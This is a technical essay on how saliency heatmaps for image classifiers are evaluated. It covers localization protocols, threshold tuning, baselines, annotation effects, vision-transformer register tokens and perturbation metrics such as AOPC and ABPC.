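Choe and colleagues therefore set up a common protocol. Each dataset has a training set with class labels, a small separate set with boxes or outlines for tuning, and a test set used only for the final score. The tuning set has ten images per class for ImageNet and about five for CUB-200. They try 30 random settings of the training options for each method and test the one that scores best on the tuning set. For datasets with boxes, the score is the share of images in which the predicted box reaches an IoU of 0.5, using the single threshold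 that gives the method its highest score across the dataset. For datasets with outlines, the score is average precision.

"Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right" re-tested class activation mapping and five later methods on three convolutional architectures and three datasets. The papers introducing the later methods had reported large gains. On CUB-200, the share of images with both the right class and a good box had risen from 49.4 to 62.3 percent. When all the methods were tested under the same protocol, class activation mapping scored 63.8 on average, and the later methods ranged from 1.1 points below it to 0.2 points above. Some of the later methods produced heatmaps that covered more of the object, but the boxes were hardly better at each method's best threshold.

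Choe and colleagues got better results by simply training a small network directly on the tuning images and their boxes. It averaged 75.7, and on CUB-200 it scored 92.0, against 68.8 for class activation mapping. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), their extended version, averaged the score over three IoU requirements (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7), and no later method beat class activation mapping overall on that measure.

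The extended version also includes explanation methods based on the gradients of the class score with respect to the pixels. On OpenImages, a dataset with object outlines, plain gradients had an average precision of 54.8, integrated gradients, which average over progressively darker copies of the image, had 57.5, and class activation mapping had 60.5. A baseline that puts a blob of heat in the middle of every image scored 46.7, higher than the 44.4 for gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image. These networks were convolutional, so the ranking may not hold for vision transformers, but the tuning problem still applies.

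BiCAM beats AGCAM by 0.014 in IoU on Pascal VOC. Su and Luo also used Pascal VOC to choose BiCAM's temperature and number of layers, evidently with the same images, since all five localization scores for the chosen setting match the final results exactly. BiCAM's IoU was 0.370 with that setting, but 0.284 with all 12 layers, as AGCAM uses, and 0.209 with four. These differences are much larger than BiCAM's lead, and a separate tuning set would be needed to show that the lead is real.

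*Winsor-CAM* (2025) rejects a fixed threshold such as 0.5 on the grounds that the distribution of heatmap values varies too much. But for each image it reports the best IoU among all settings of the method's adjustable parameter, and compares this with a single result from plain Grad-CAM. This can put the method ahead even if no single setting beats Grad-CAM on average. If one setting scores 0.4 and 0.6 on two images and another scores 0.6 and 0.4, each averages 0.5. Picking the better setting for each image raises the average to 0.6, but a user without boxes couldn't make that choice.

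### Choosing the cut without boxes

The 2020 protocol is open to a similar objection because it uses the test boxes to pick the best threshold. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, wanted scores that someone with only class labels could achieve. They first showed how much using the boxes raised the scores. On CUB-200, class activation mapping found a good box in 70.4 percent of the images when they used boxes to choose both the trained model and the threshold, but in 29.4 percent when they used only class labels. On ImageNet, the score fell from 64.1 to 46.8 percent.

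Localization accuracy tends to peak early in training and then fall while classification accuracy is still rising, so choosing the checkpoint that classifies best often means choosing one that localizes badly.

Their remedy is to use existing software to draw approximate boxes on the tuning images. They tried three sources: Selective Search, which groups similar pixels and needs no training; a region proposal network, trained on boxes from other datasets; and CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. When a source proposed several boxes, they kept those that contained the point with the highest value on a classifier's map. They then used the approximate boxes to choose both the model and the threshold. With CLIP's boxes, class activation mapping scored 68.0 percent on CUB-200 and 63.9 percent on ImageNet, nearly as high as with human-made boxes.

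Selective Search produced poor boxes, with an average IoU of only 0.40 with the human-made boxes on CUB-200. Using them to choose the model, and the test boxes to choose the threshold, still gave class activation mapping a score of 61.2 percent. Using them to choose the threshold as well lowered the score to 22.8 percent. For SAT, a 2023 method built on a small vision transformer, the score fell from 91.3 to 28.0 percent. Rough boxes may therefore be enough to choose a model, but a badly chosen threshold can ruin a good model's score.

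I think this improves on tuning with test boxes, though "without manual boxes" is slightly overstated for the region proposal network, which was trained on boxes that people drew for other datasets.

Practice since then is mixed. *TeD-Loc* (2025) follows the 2020 protocol and evaluates its maps at many thresholds. *Region-CAM* (2025) plots its localization results against the threshold and scores higher than its three competitors at every value. It also reports the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The plot is stronger evidence, since the average can be higher for one of two maps that order the pixels equally well. The simplest precaution when comparing heatmap methods on a vision transformer is to choose a threshold for each method on separate images and report average precision beside the IoU.

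### From a marked region to a box

Even with a fixed threshold, the tester has to decide how to turn the marked region into a box. Suppose a map marks the four object cells in the top-left corner of a 4 × 4 grid, plus one stray cell in the bottom-right corner. A box around the largest connected group fits the object exactly and has an IoU of 1. A single box around all the marked cells covers the entire grid and has an IoU of 0.25. If the tester skips the box and compares the marked cells directly with the object cells, the IoU is 0.8.

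All these rules are in use. The first version of the 2020 protocol boxed the largest group, and the revised version boxes every group and keeps the best match. Leem and Seo also box every group. Isolated bright spots, which are common in heatmaps from Attention Rollout and the LRP-based method, lower the score most under a rule that draws one box around all the groups.

The score also depends on whether the annotation is a box or an outline. A box around a bird with spread wings contains a lot of sky. If the bird fills half of its box, a map that follows the bird's outline perfectly has an IoU of 1 with the outlined region but only 0.5 with the box, unless the tester also draws a box around the map's highlighted region and compares the two boxes.

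*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) measured several of these effects for convolutional networks that detect signs of disease in X-rays. Changing either the threshold or the rule for drawing boxes moved the scores by more than most of the differences that papers report between methods. How much the box rule lowered the scores depended on how fragmented the marked region was.

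Qiu also calculates how much the size of a box limits its score. If a box is ρ times as large as the annotation, its IoU is at most 1/ρ. It reaches that limit when it contains the whole annotation, because the overlap is then the annotation and the combined area is the box. With one of the networks, the typical box from class activation mapping had 5.92 times the area of the annotation, which limits the IoU to 0.17 however the box is placed. For Grad-CAM the factor was 2.80 and the limit 0.36. Some X-ray studies instead divide the overlap by the area of the predicted box, but a method can raise that score just by drawing smaller boxes.

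Many studies then convert the IoU into a pass or a fail, usually with a threshold of 0.5. An IoU of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.95, while 0.49 is a fail. Murtaza and colleagues compared the pass rate with the average IoU and found that the two can rank methods differently. On ImageNet, class activation mapping had a slightly higher pass rate (64.1 percent) than Hide-and-Seek (63.8 percent), which hides random patches during training, but a slightly lower average IoU (0.579 against 0.585). They recommend the average IoU, which Leem and Seo report.

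### What a map with no information would score

The plain average IoU has a different weakness. When objects are large, even marking the whole image can score well. The first four rows of this table use the box shares estimated earlier, and the last two apply the same formula to Su and Luo's results. The whole-image figures are rough calculations from published averages, so only the larger differences mean much.

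| Test set | Whole image, estimated IoU | AGCAM's IoU |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (Leem and Seo) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| VOC, one class (Leem and Seo) | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| CUB-200 (Leem and Seo) | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| VOC, several classes (Leem and Seo) | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| VOC (Su and Luo) | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| COCO (Su and Luo) | 0.13 | 0.28 |

AGCAM's score of 0.28 on COCO is better evidence that its map finds the object than its higher score of 0.53 on single-class VOC images. Marking the whole image would nearly match AGCAM's score on VOC but would reach only about half of its score on COCO.

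On ImageNet, BiCAM's IoU of 0.54 is barely above the estimated score for marking the whole image. Its precision of 0.59 is closer to the 0.52 that marking the whole image would give than to AGCAM's 0.83.

Dabkowski and Gal (2017) measured baselines for the pass rate in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. A box around the whole image failed on 59.7 percent of the ImageNet validation images and passed on the other 40.3 percent, so an annotated box covers more than half of the picture in about two images out of five. A centred box with half the image's area failed on 46.3 percent, which was better than class activation mapping (48.1 percent) and a version of LRP (57.8 percent), both of which used a trained network, GoogLeNet. The centred box's pass rate was therefore 53.7 percent, close to the 52.5 percent for Choe and colleagues' central blob of heat on their ImageNet images.

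*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the official description of the dataset, reports that a single object fills 35.8 percent of the picture on average and that there are 1.61 labelled objects per picture. The estimate of 0.52 is probably higher because it covers all the boxes in a picture together and because Leem and Seo left out misclassified images, in which the object may well be smaller. If 0.52 is too high, AGCAM's advantage over marking the whole picture is larger than the table suggests.

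Comparing a method with marking the whole image tests whether it does better than using no position information. Qiu uses a stricter control that keeps the size of each predicted box and changes only its position. The box is centred in the image, placed at random or shifted, and the method has to beat whichever of these does best for each finding. On one X-ray dataset, class activation mapping and Grad-CAM beat the control for only two to four of seven findings, and on another for two of eight. Three radiologists beat it for four to seven findings, so the standard can be met.

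At a lenient setting, a box in a fixed position passed every time for an enlarged heart, because the heart is always in about the same place. Leaving out enlarged hearts lowered the average score of class activation mapping from 0.49 to 0.42. Photographs of birds or dogs vary more than X-rays, but people tend to put the subject in the middle. The same fixed-box control would be easy to run on vision transformer heatmaps.

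Scores that don't depend on a threshold should also be compared with simple control maps. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tests heatmaps that are meant to show which part of a photograph AI has altered. On 200 images, a map that only marks edges scored 0.650 in the pointing game, higher than every real method that returned a map for all the images. The best real method had an average precision of 0.466, compared with 0.462 for a map that marks the centre and 0.170 for a random map. If it had been compared only with the random map, the method would have looked very successful.

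### Which images count

Leem and Seo leave out images that the model classifies wrongly. It is also common to score every image using the heatmap for the true class, or to count a wrong prediction as a localization failure. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and the heatmap for the true class gives a good box in 56 of these and in 9 of the other 20. Leaving out the errors gives a score of 56/80, or 70 percent. Scoring every image gives 65 percent, and counting errors as failures gives 56 percent.

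Choe and colleagues reject the last policy because it mixes classification with localization. With one architecture on CUB-200, class activation mapping scored 73.2 percent when they supplied the true class but 56.1 percent when the model also had to classify the bird correctly. Under that policy, a method can appear to localize better just because its network classifies better. In the extended study, for example, Hide-and-Seek averaged 2.8 points higher than class activation mapping in classification accuracy but localized worse.

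Excluding images the model misclassifies doesn't bias the comparison when all the methods explain the same trained model, as in Leem and Seo's test, because every method is then scored on the same images. When the models differ, more of the difficult images are excluded for a weaker model, so its heatmaps may score better than those of a stronger one.

Leem and Seo exclude misclassified images because they consider heatmaps for wrong predictions unreliable. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) gives some evidence against this for classifiers that average over all image positions before computing the class scores. These scores can be decomposed exactly by position, as in class activation mapping, so Karjauv could read off a predicted class at every position. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are very hard for classifiers, five models were right on only 3.8 to 23.3 percent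 of the images. But in 30.6 to 56.9 percent of the images, at least one position had the true class as its top prediction, which shows that averaging often obscured evidence for the true class.

This doesn't show that the evidence was in the right place, because ImageNet-A has no boxes. On ordinary ImageNet images, the two transformers in the study predicted the true class somewhere in the background about 90 percent of the time. When Karjauv covered the object, this fell to 36 and 38 percent, so attention had apparently carried information about the object to other positions. The standard ViT-Base also computes its scores from the [CLS] token instead of an average, so the exact decomposition doesn't apply to it. Still, a wrong prediction is a poor reason to assume that a heatmap for the true class is useless. Reporting misclassified images separately would be more informative than dropping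 them.

Leem and Seo also leave images with more than one labelled class out of their main VOC results. AGCAM does much worse on those images. Choe and colleagues likewise removed images with several labels when they built their OpenImages test. This makes scoring simpler, but it removes the images that best test whether a heatmap is class-specific. If a picture shows only a dog on grass, a map of whatever stands out will probably highlight the dog, so the test can't distinguish it from a map of the evidence for "dog".

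ImageNet still has this problem, even with one label per picture, because many of its photographs also show other objects that the model can recognise. Its boxes cover only objects of the labelled class, so a tester who asks for a second heatmap for one of the other objects has no box to score it against. VOC and COCO annotate several classes in the same picture, so a tester can score heatmaps for two of them and check that the heat moves when the class changes.

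## Whether a heatmap that covers the object explains the decision

Even with a fair threshold, separate tuning images and a strict baseline, a high localization score shows only that the heat lies on the labelled object. Anyone who reads it as evidence that the heatmap explains the classifier's decision also assumes four things:

- The classifier based its decision on the object.
- It used the whole object and not just a part.
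- The annotated box or outline marks the evidence it used.
- A heatmap would land on the object only if it tracked what the classifier did.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 100 pictures of boats, relying on the boat in 80 and on the water in 20. A perfectly faithful heatmap would highlight the boat in 80 pictures and the water in 20, so its localization accuracy would be 80 percent. A method that always highlights the boat would score 100 percent. The extra 20 points come from the pictures where its explanation is wrong, which are also the ones where a user most needs a warning that the classifier relied on the water.

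### Decisions based on something other than the object

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, measured how much ViT-B/16 relies on the surroundings of an object, without using any of the usual heatmap methods. A transformer accepts any number of tokens, so they deleted one patch's token at a time and recorded the drop Δ in the model's confidence in the labelled class. They then compared the drops for patches outside and inside the annotated box:

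A-TSI = mean Δ outside / mean Δ inside

M-TSI = largest Δ outside / largest Δ inside

(TSI stands for "token spuriosity index".) A value above 1 means that the patches outside the box mattered more.

They tested a model trained with labels and two models of the same architecture, DINO and MAE, that were first trained on unlabeled images. All three correctly classified 26,317 ImageNet validation images, excluding those where the box fills nearly the whole picture. On these images, A-TSI averaged 0.54 for the label-trained model, 0.33 for DINO and 0.61 for MAE. So for the label-trained model, a typical patch outside the box mattered about half as much as one inside.

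The outside patches can still have a large combined effect, because there are often more of them. For boxes covering 41 to 80 patches, the label-trained model's A-TSI averaged 0.47. If the box covers 60 patches, the other 136 have a combined effect of 0.47 × 136 / 60 = 1.07 times that of the patches inside. By this rough estimate, about half of the measured effect comes from outside the box. The true share may be smaller, because deleting one patch at a time misses evidence duplicated across patches. For example, if either of two wheels is enough to identify a car, deleting one has no effect.

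The highest M-TSI values among correctly classified images belonged to the same three classes for every model: space bar, puck and ping-pong ball (4.99, 3.84 and 3.35 for the label-trained model). Kang and colleagues inspected several hundred high-scoring images and found that the models often responded to the people playing a sport instead of the ball. In other images, the influential patches lay on a watermark.

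I would discount the figures for tiny objects somewhat. A ping-pong ball may occupy a single patch, so M-TSI compares the drop for that patch with the largest drop among the 195 others. Even if the drops were pure noise, the largest would almost always lie outside the box. A-TSI doesn't have this bias. For boxes of up to 40 patches, it was 0.37 for the label-trained model, which means that on average a patch on a small object mattered nearly three times as much as a patch elsewhere.

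In some pictures, the label-trained model relied on the surroundings while DINO and MAE relied on the object. The annotated box is the same for all three models, so their heatmaps would get different localization scores even if each were faithful.

In medical images the gap between accuracy and localization can be much wider. Cedro and Chlebus, whose results on pet photographs appeared earlier, tested whether larger models give better-localized heatmaps, using nine convolutional networks and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16. Besides the pet photographs, they used two sets of chest X-rays, one showing COVID-19 infections and the other showing pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They trained each model three times on each dataset, applied five heatmap methods and measured localization with both rank accuracy and their own score for signed maps.

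Model size made little consistent difference. Of 90 comparisons within a family of models, the largest model was best in 11, a smaller one matched or beat it in 31, and 48 showed no significant difference. Most of the significant differences were small.

The pneumothorax results bear more directly on whether accurate localization explains a decision. The models' AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.87. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. But rank accuracy was only 0.009 to 0.033. The annotated outlines cover 1.4 percent of the image on average, so a random ordering of the pixels would score about 0.014. On the COVID-19 images, the two transformers classified almost perfectly, yet their rank accuracy was between 0.20 and 0.30, compared with about 0.18 for a random ordering.

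Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the pneumothorax models may rely on cues outside the annotated regions. They add that such small outlines make the scores very sensitive to slight position errors. The heatmaps may also be poor, which seems likely for Grad-CAM on the transformers. Cedro and Chlebus took its feature map from a normalization step after the last attention step. In a standard ViT, no information passes between tokens after that attention step, and the classifier uses only the [CLS] token. The gradient of the class score is therefore zero for every patch token at the normalization step, so it can't show which patches mattered. Grad-CAM's rank accuracy on the two transformers was close to that of a random ordering on all three datasets.

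The other four methods don't have this defect, but they still reached only 0.018 to 0.026 on pneumothorax with the transformers. The study is good evidence that a model can predict well while its heatmaps miss the annotated region. It doesn't establish whether the models or the heatmaps were at fault.

### When part of the object is enough

A classifier that does rely on the object may need only a small part of it. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) illustrate this in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* with three heatmaps for a picture of the digit 3. One is random. Another covers the whole digit and would get a perfect localization score, but Samek and colleagues consider it useless as an explanation because the highlighted pixels alone don't distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a 9. The third marks the horizontal bar and the empty space on the left where the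 other digits have a stroke.

Each digit on an alarm clock is made from seven bars. A 3 lights five of them (the top, middle and bottom bars and the two on the right), and an 8 lights all seven. A 3 therefore differs from an 8 only in the two unlit bars on the left, which aren't part of the digit. A heatmap that marks these two bars and the middle one has one true positive, two false positives and four false negatives, so its IoU with the lit digit is 1/7, or 0.14. A heatmap that marks all five lit bars has an IoU of 1, even though an 8 lights those five bars too.

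Samek and colleagues favour the selective heatmap partly because it matches human intuition. That makes the heatmap plausible, but a particular classifier might distinguish the digits in some other way. The evidence a classifier needs also depends on the available classes. If a model only had to tell a 3 from a 1, almost any part of the digit's left half might be enough. ImageNet has many dog breeds, and a general dog shape is good evidence for "dog" but poor evidence for one breed over another.

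The LRP-based method's low recall on ImageNet is hard to interpret. Chefer and colleagues left open whether a heatmap should fill the object. If the classifier uses only a small part of the object, the method's narrow maps may explain its decision correctly.

### What the annotation marks

Annotators draw boxes around the labelled object, but not always consistently. Kang and colleagues show two ImageNet pictures of rapeseed, one with a box around a few plants and the other with one around the whole field. They also show nearly identical pictures of keyboards, some labelled "typewriter keyboard" and others "space bar". If a classifier uses the keys in all of the keyboard pictures, a faithful heatmap will match the "typewriter keyboard" boxes but extend far outside the "space bar" boxes.

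More precise annotation helps only a little. Kang and colleagues repeated their analysis with object outlines for 12,419 images, and in most cases the two ratios changed by less than 0.05. The larger changes came mainly from objects that fill little of their box, such as diagonal or sparse ones. An outline excludes the background inside the box, but it can't mark a watermark, a player or the missing stroke of a 3.

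Kang and colleagues set aside the images at the other extreme, where the boxes cover more than 160 of the 196 patches. There are 11,221 of these images, or 22 percent of the ImageNet validation set. A patch chosen at random would fall inside such a box more than 80 percent of the time, so a hit there provides almost no information about the heatmap.

### Background tokens that hold information about the object

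In a vision transformer, evidence from the object's pixels can reach the [CLS] token through a token in the background. The best-known case is the unusually long tokens that Darcet and colleagues discovered. In their tests on CUB-200, one of the datasets used for localization, a simple classifier named the bird species correctly 84.9 percent of the time from a single long token, compared with 18.6 percent from an ordinary token and 91.3 percent from the [CLS] token. Long tokens mostly occur on uniform background, so a heatmap that peaks there would count as missing the bird, even though the token holds a lot of information about it.

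Baxevanakis and colleagues found the same pattern in some smaller models. With DeiT3-M, which learns from labels, a single long token was enough to classify 79.0 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 69.2 percent for an ordinary token. With OpenCLIP-B, which learns from images and captions, the figures were 69.5 and 59.2 percent. But in PVT-b2, a transformer that reduces its grid of tokens in stages, the longest tokens did worse than ordinary ones, at 63.5 percent compared with 69.3 percent.

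A token may contain information that the model doesn't use. Jiang and Dravid tested this by intervening on the neurons that create the long tokens in an OpenCLIP model. When they set these neurons to zero, accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20 percent. When they instead moved the large values into an extra token outside the image, accuracy stayed at 71.3 percent. They could also move the values to patches they chose, even in the shape of a heart, and the [CLS] token's attention moved with them. The model therefore needs these large values somewhere, but not at any particular place in the picture. The [CLS] token does attend to the tokens that hold them, but the location of such an attention peak isn't evidence that the pixels there mattered.

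The same intervention, moving the long tokens out of the image, raised localization accuracy by about 20 points for a method that finds objects from a transformer's internal features. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy, measured with a simple classifier on its features, stayed at 86.3 percent. So localization can improve greatly while classification accuracy barely changes.

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue that long tokens don't fully explain poor localization in vision transformers. They computed how similar each patch's final token is to the [CLS] token and checked whether the most similar patch lay inside the object's box. For a ViT trained on labels, it did in 42.7 percent of the images. The figure was 68.4 percent for a convolutional network, using an average over all positions in place of the [CLS] token. An object covers about 36 percent of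 an ImageNet picture on average, so the transformer's score is not far above chance. Adding registers removed the long tokens but barely changed the score, which was 41.5 percent.

Shi and colleagues then covered patches of the input picture and ran the classifier again. Covering the half of the patches whose tokens were most similar to the [CLS] token didn't reduce accuracy, and for ViT-B/16, covering high-scoring patches could raise it by 1.2 percent. Covering the least similar patches reduced accuracy by up to 60 percent when 70 percent of the picture was covered.

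Their explanation is that object information spreads into the background early in training, because labels describe only the whole picture and attention connects distant patches. When they restricted attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller ViT, the most similar patch fell inside the box in 59.8 percent of images, up from 50.1 percent. However, classification accuracy dropped from 72.3 to 63.9 percent.

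The covering experiment supports this explanation, though similarity is weaker evidence of use than Jiang and Dravid's intervention. A background token may resemble the [CLS] token simply because both received the same information from the object. Shi and colleagues also call these background patches "shortcuts", which could be confused with the case of the boat recognised by its water. The background pixels are the evidence in the boat case, but here they are not needed, and only the tokens at their positions carry information.

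A heatmap of a transformer can therefore be designed to show either where the evidence came from or where the [CLS] token picked it up. If the [CLS] token gets information about a bird from a patch of sky, the first kind of map should highlight the bird and the second should highlight the sky. AGCAM does neither fully, since it doesn't trace information back to the bird and its sigmoid lowers the peak on the sky.

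Suppose the [CLS] token gets 40 percent of its information about the bird through one sky token and 5 percent through each of 12 bird tokens. After rescaling, the sky patch has a value of 1 and each bird patch 0.125, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps only the sky patch and the IoU is 0. If smoothing then raises the bird patches to 0.8, the threshold keeps all 13 patches and the IoU rises to 12/13, or 0.92. The map localizes the bird better, but a viewer can no longer tell that the sky token carried eight times as much information as any bird token.

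The experiments above do not show whether this happens with AGCAM. They measured attention, token lengths and similarities, but did not compare AGCAM's maps with and without the long tokens. One could test this by looking for long tokens in the classifier that Leem and Seo used, moving them into an extra token as Jiang and Dravid did, and comparing AGCAM with a version that keeps softmax. If the softmax version lost its background peaks while the class scores stayed the same, then the peaks marked tokens used for storage, which AGCAM's smoothing hides.

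### Good localization for other reasons

A heatmap can cover the object without depending on the classifier it is meant to explain. The output of Choe and colleagues' small network, trained directly on boxes, would do very well in the localization test if presented as an explanation of a different classifier, even though the network had no access to that classifier.

Changing the classifier can also raise the score. Gupta, Lakhotia and colleagues (2022), in *ViTOL*, start from the observation that classifiers tend to rely on the most distinctive part of an object, so their heatmaps cover too little of it. For a method meant to find whole objects, this is a defect. Their remedy is to add a step to every layer of a ViT during training:

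1. Average the numbers in each token's vector to get one value per token.
2. In 75 percent of cases, chosen at random, set to zero every token whose value is at least 90 percent of the highest.
3. In the remaining cases, multiply each token by the sigmoid of its value, which keeps the informative tokens in play.

Removing the most active tokens forces the model to use evidence from other parts of the object. This adds no trainable parameters. Gupta and colleagues remove tokens only during training, then compute heatmaps with either the LRP-based method or gradient attention rollout, which uses attention weights instead of propagated relevance.

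The following table gives the share of images whose box meets the IoU requirement, averaged over requirements of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Within each row, the heatmap method stays the same and only the training of the model, DeiT-B, changes.

| Dataset and heatmap method | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, gradient attention rollout | 62.82 | 69.17 |
| ImageNet, Attention Rollout | 45.94 | 46.51 |
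| CUB-200, gradient attention rollout | 70.79 | 72.42 |
| CUB-200, Attention Rollout | 49.75 | 57.42 |

Gradient attention rollout gained more than six points on ImageNet after the model was retrained. Its formula didn't change, so it can't have become better at tracking models. Most likely, the retrained model uses more of each object and the heatmap reflects this. In that case, the original model's narrow map and the retrained model's broad map could both be faithful, but it would be a mistake to use the broad map to explain the original model.

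Even that reading needs some caution, because the gain from retraining depends on both the heatmap method and the dataset. On ImageNet nearly all the gain appears with gradient attention rollout, while on CUB-200 most of it appears with Attention Rollout. Bounding boxes can't show which method more accurately describes how the model changed.

Broader coverage may also reduce classification accuracy. On the smaller DeiT-S, the retrained model classified 71.8 percent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 74.3 percent for TS-CAM. Gupta and colleagues warn that dropping too many informative patches can make the model misclassify the object.

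### What localization can still test

Localization is more informative when a picture contains two labelled objects, because boxes for both can reveal a class-agnostic heatmap, which marks the same region for either class. If the boxes don't overlap, any part of that region lies in at most one of them, so the precisions for the two classes add up to at most 1 and their mean is at most 0.5. On VOC pictures with several classes, AGCAM's mean precision was 0.58 and Attention Rollout's was 0.31. Real boxes do overlap, which loosens the limit, but the comparison still gives some evidence of whether a heatmap responds to the class.

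A class-specific heatmap isn't necessarily faithful, since an object detector that receives the class name would pass the same test. The test can also penalise a faithful heatmap if the classifier uses one object as evidence for another. For example, if the classifier recognises a ping-pong ball mainly by the player, a faithful heatmap for "ping-pong ball" would highlight the player, and a tester with bounding boxes for both would conclude that the method had confused the two.

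The case for localization is stronger when any sound decision has to rely on the marked region. A diagnosis of pneumothorax should depend on signs of air around the lung. If a heatmap highlights the edge of the X-ray instead, either the heatmap is wrong or the classifier is using a shortcut, and a hospital would want to know about either problem. Cedro and Chlebus recommend localization scores alongside accuracy for this kind of audit. Benchmarks with planted evidence apply the same principle, because their designers decide which region the classifier has to use.

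Deleting tokens can help distinguish a bad heatmap from a bad classifier. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned three transformers to classify masses in mammograms and then removed tokens one at a time. In some images, removing tokens outside the breast, such as those on fat tissue of the chest, strongly changed the prediction. This finding is about the classifier itself, because they observed its output change.

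## How the perturbation test ranks heatmaps

The perturbation test scores a heatmap by removing parts of the image in the order the heatmap ranks them and measuring how the classifier's output changes. It doesn't use boxes or outlines of the object, so a heatmap that marks the water around a boat can score well if the classifier relied on the water.

### Removing the most relevant regions first

Samek and colleagues set out the test for colour images in 2015. They treat a heatmap as a ranking of regions by importance and remove the regions in that order, which they call "most relevant first", or MoRF. A better ranking should remove the evidence for the class earlier, so the class score should drop sooner.

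Suppose the heatmap ranks the regions r₁, r₂, and so on, and the tester removes the first L of them. Starting from the original image x⁽⁰⁾, each step removes one more region:

x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, rₖ)

Here g is the operation that removes a region, for example by painting over it. If f is the class score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop from the original score:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

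The tester then averages this over all images. A larger AOPC means an earlier or deeper drop.

Samek and colleagues tested heatmaps for convolutional networks on 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two scene datasets, SUN397 and MIT Places. They divided each image into 9 × 9 pixel regions and removed each region by replacing its pixels with random values, because they counted a region as relevant only if arbitrary replacements lowered the score. They removed the first 100 regions, or 15.7 percent of the image, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. Both the heatmap and the score were for the class the network predicted, so the test needed no labels.

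Samek and his co-authors compared LRP with sensitivity maps, deconvolution maps and a random order. Sensitivity maps show how strongly the class score reacts to a small change in each pixel, and deconvolution maps project the network's activity back to the pixels. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three datasets, followed by deconvolution. Samek and several of his co-authors had helped develop LRP, but they argue that the test doesn't favour it because the test doesn't depend on LRP's rule for conserving relevance.

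The random order was a useful baseline. On SUN397, the sensitivity maps did worse than random, although the score still fell as regions were removed. On MIT Places, with the same classifier, they did better than random, at least at first. The classifier was trained on MIT Places, and Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to its gradients being less reliable on images unlike its training data.

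### The area between two curves

The tester can also remove the least relevant regions first (LeRF). A good ranking should then keep the score high for as long as possible. If Mₖ is the class score after k removals in MoRF order and Nₖ is the score after k removals in LeRF order, the area between the perturbation curves (ABPC) is

ABPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ₌₀ᴸ (Nₖ − Mₖ)

where L now usually covers the whole picture. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, explains in its catalogue of explanation metrics that the two orders test different things. A steep MoRF curve suggests that the classifier needed the top-ranked regions, while a flat LeRF curve suggests that those regions were sufficient without the rest.

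A model with four patches shows how the calculation works. Let the patches contribute 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 to the class score, and let the score be the sum of the contributions of the patches still present. A heatmap that ranks them correctly gives these curves:

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| LeRF | 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
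| Difference | 0 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0 |

The differences add up to 1.5, so ABPC is 1.5/5 = 0.30. AOPC over all four removals is 0.65. Reversing the heatmap's ranking swaps the two curves and gives an ABPC of −0.30. Random rankings have an average ABPC of 0, because every ranking is as likely as its reverse. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) applies the same measure to language models. It uses two independent random orders as its baseline and also predicts a result close to zero.

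For any additive model, one can write ABPC in terms of each patch's contribution w and its rank r in the heatmap, where rank 1 is the most relevant:

ABPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ w · (L + 1 − 2r)

With four patches, the ranks have weights of 3, 1, −1 and −3. Swapping two patches with adjacent ranks lowers ABPC more when their contributions differ more. Swapping the patches that contribute 0.5 and 0.3 lowers ABPC from 0.30 to 0.22, while swapping those that contribute 0.15 and 0.05 lowers it only to 0.26.

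Under this formula, the best possible score depends on the model and the picture. In the example, no heatmap can exceed 0.30. If one patch contributed everything, the best heatmap would score 0.60, and if all four contributed equally, every heatmap would score 0. An ABPC of 0.37 therefore doesn't mean that a heatmap is 37 percent faithful. Samek and colleagues saw a similar effect with AOPC. Their methods beat the random order by much less on the two scene datasets than on ImageNet, which they attribute to cluttered scenes containing evidence almost everywhere.

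In an additive model, the LeRF curve adds no information because it is the MoRF curve rotated by 180 degrees. Real classifiers are not additive, so the two curves can rank methods differently. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) give an example with three methods in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. When they filled the removed regions with content from random training images, integrated gradients came first in the MoRF test and last in the LeRF test.

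Blücher and colleagues recommend combining the curves into the symmetric relevance gain, which is the same quantity as ABPC, because either curve alone depends heavily on how fast the score falls when regions are removed in random order. If N, M and R are the areas under the LeRF, MoRF and random-order curves, the LeRF area exceeds the random-order area by N − R, and the MoRF area falls short of it by R − M. Adding these two differences cancels R and gives N − M.

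### Deletion, insertion and other versions

The same test appears under several names. Chefer and colleagues call the MoRF version "positive perturbation" and the LeRF version "negative perturbation". *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the names "deletion" and "insertion". Deletion is the area under the MoRF curve, so lower is better. Insertion starts from an image without its details and adds the most relevant pixels first, so higher is better.

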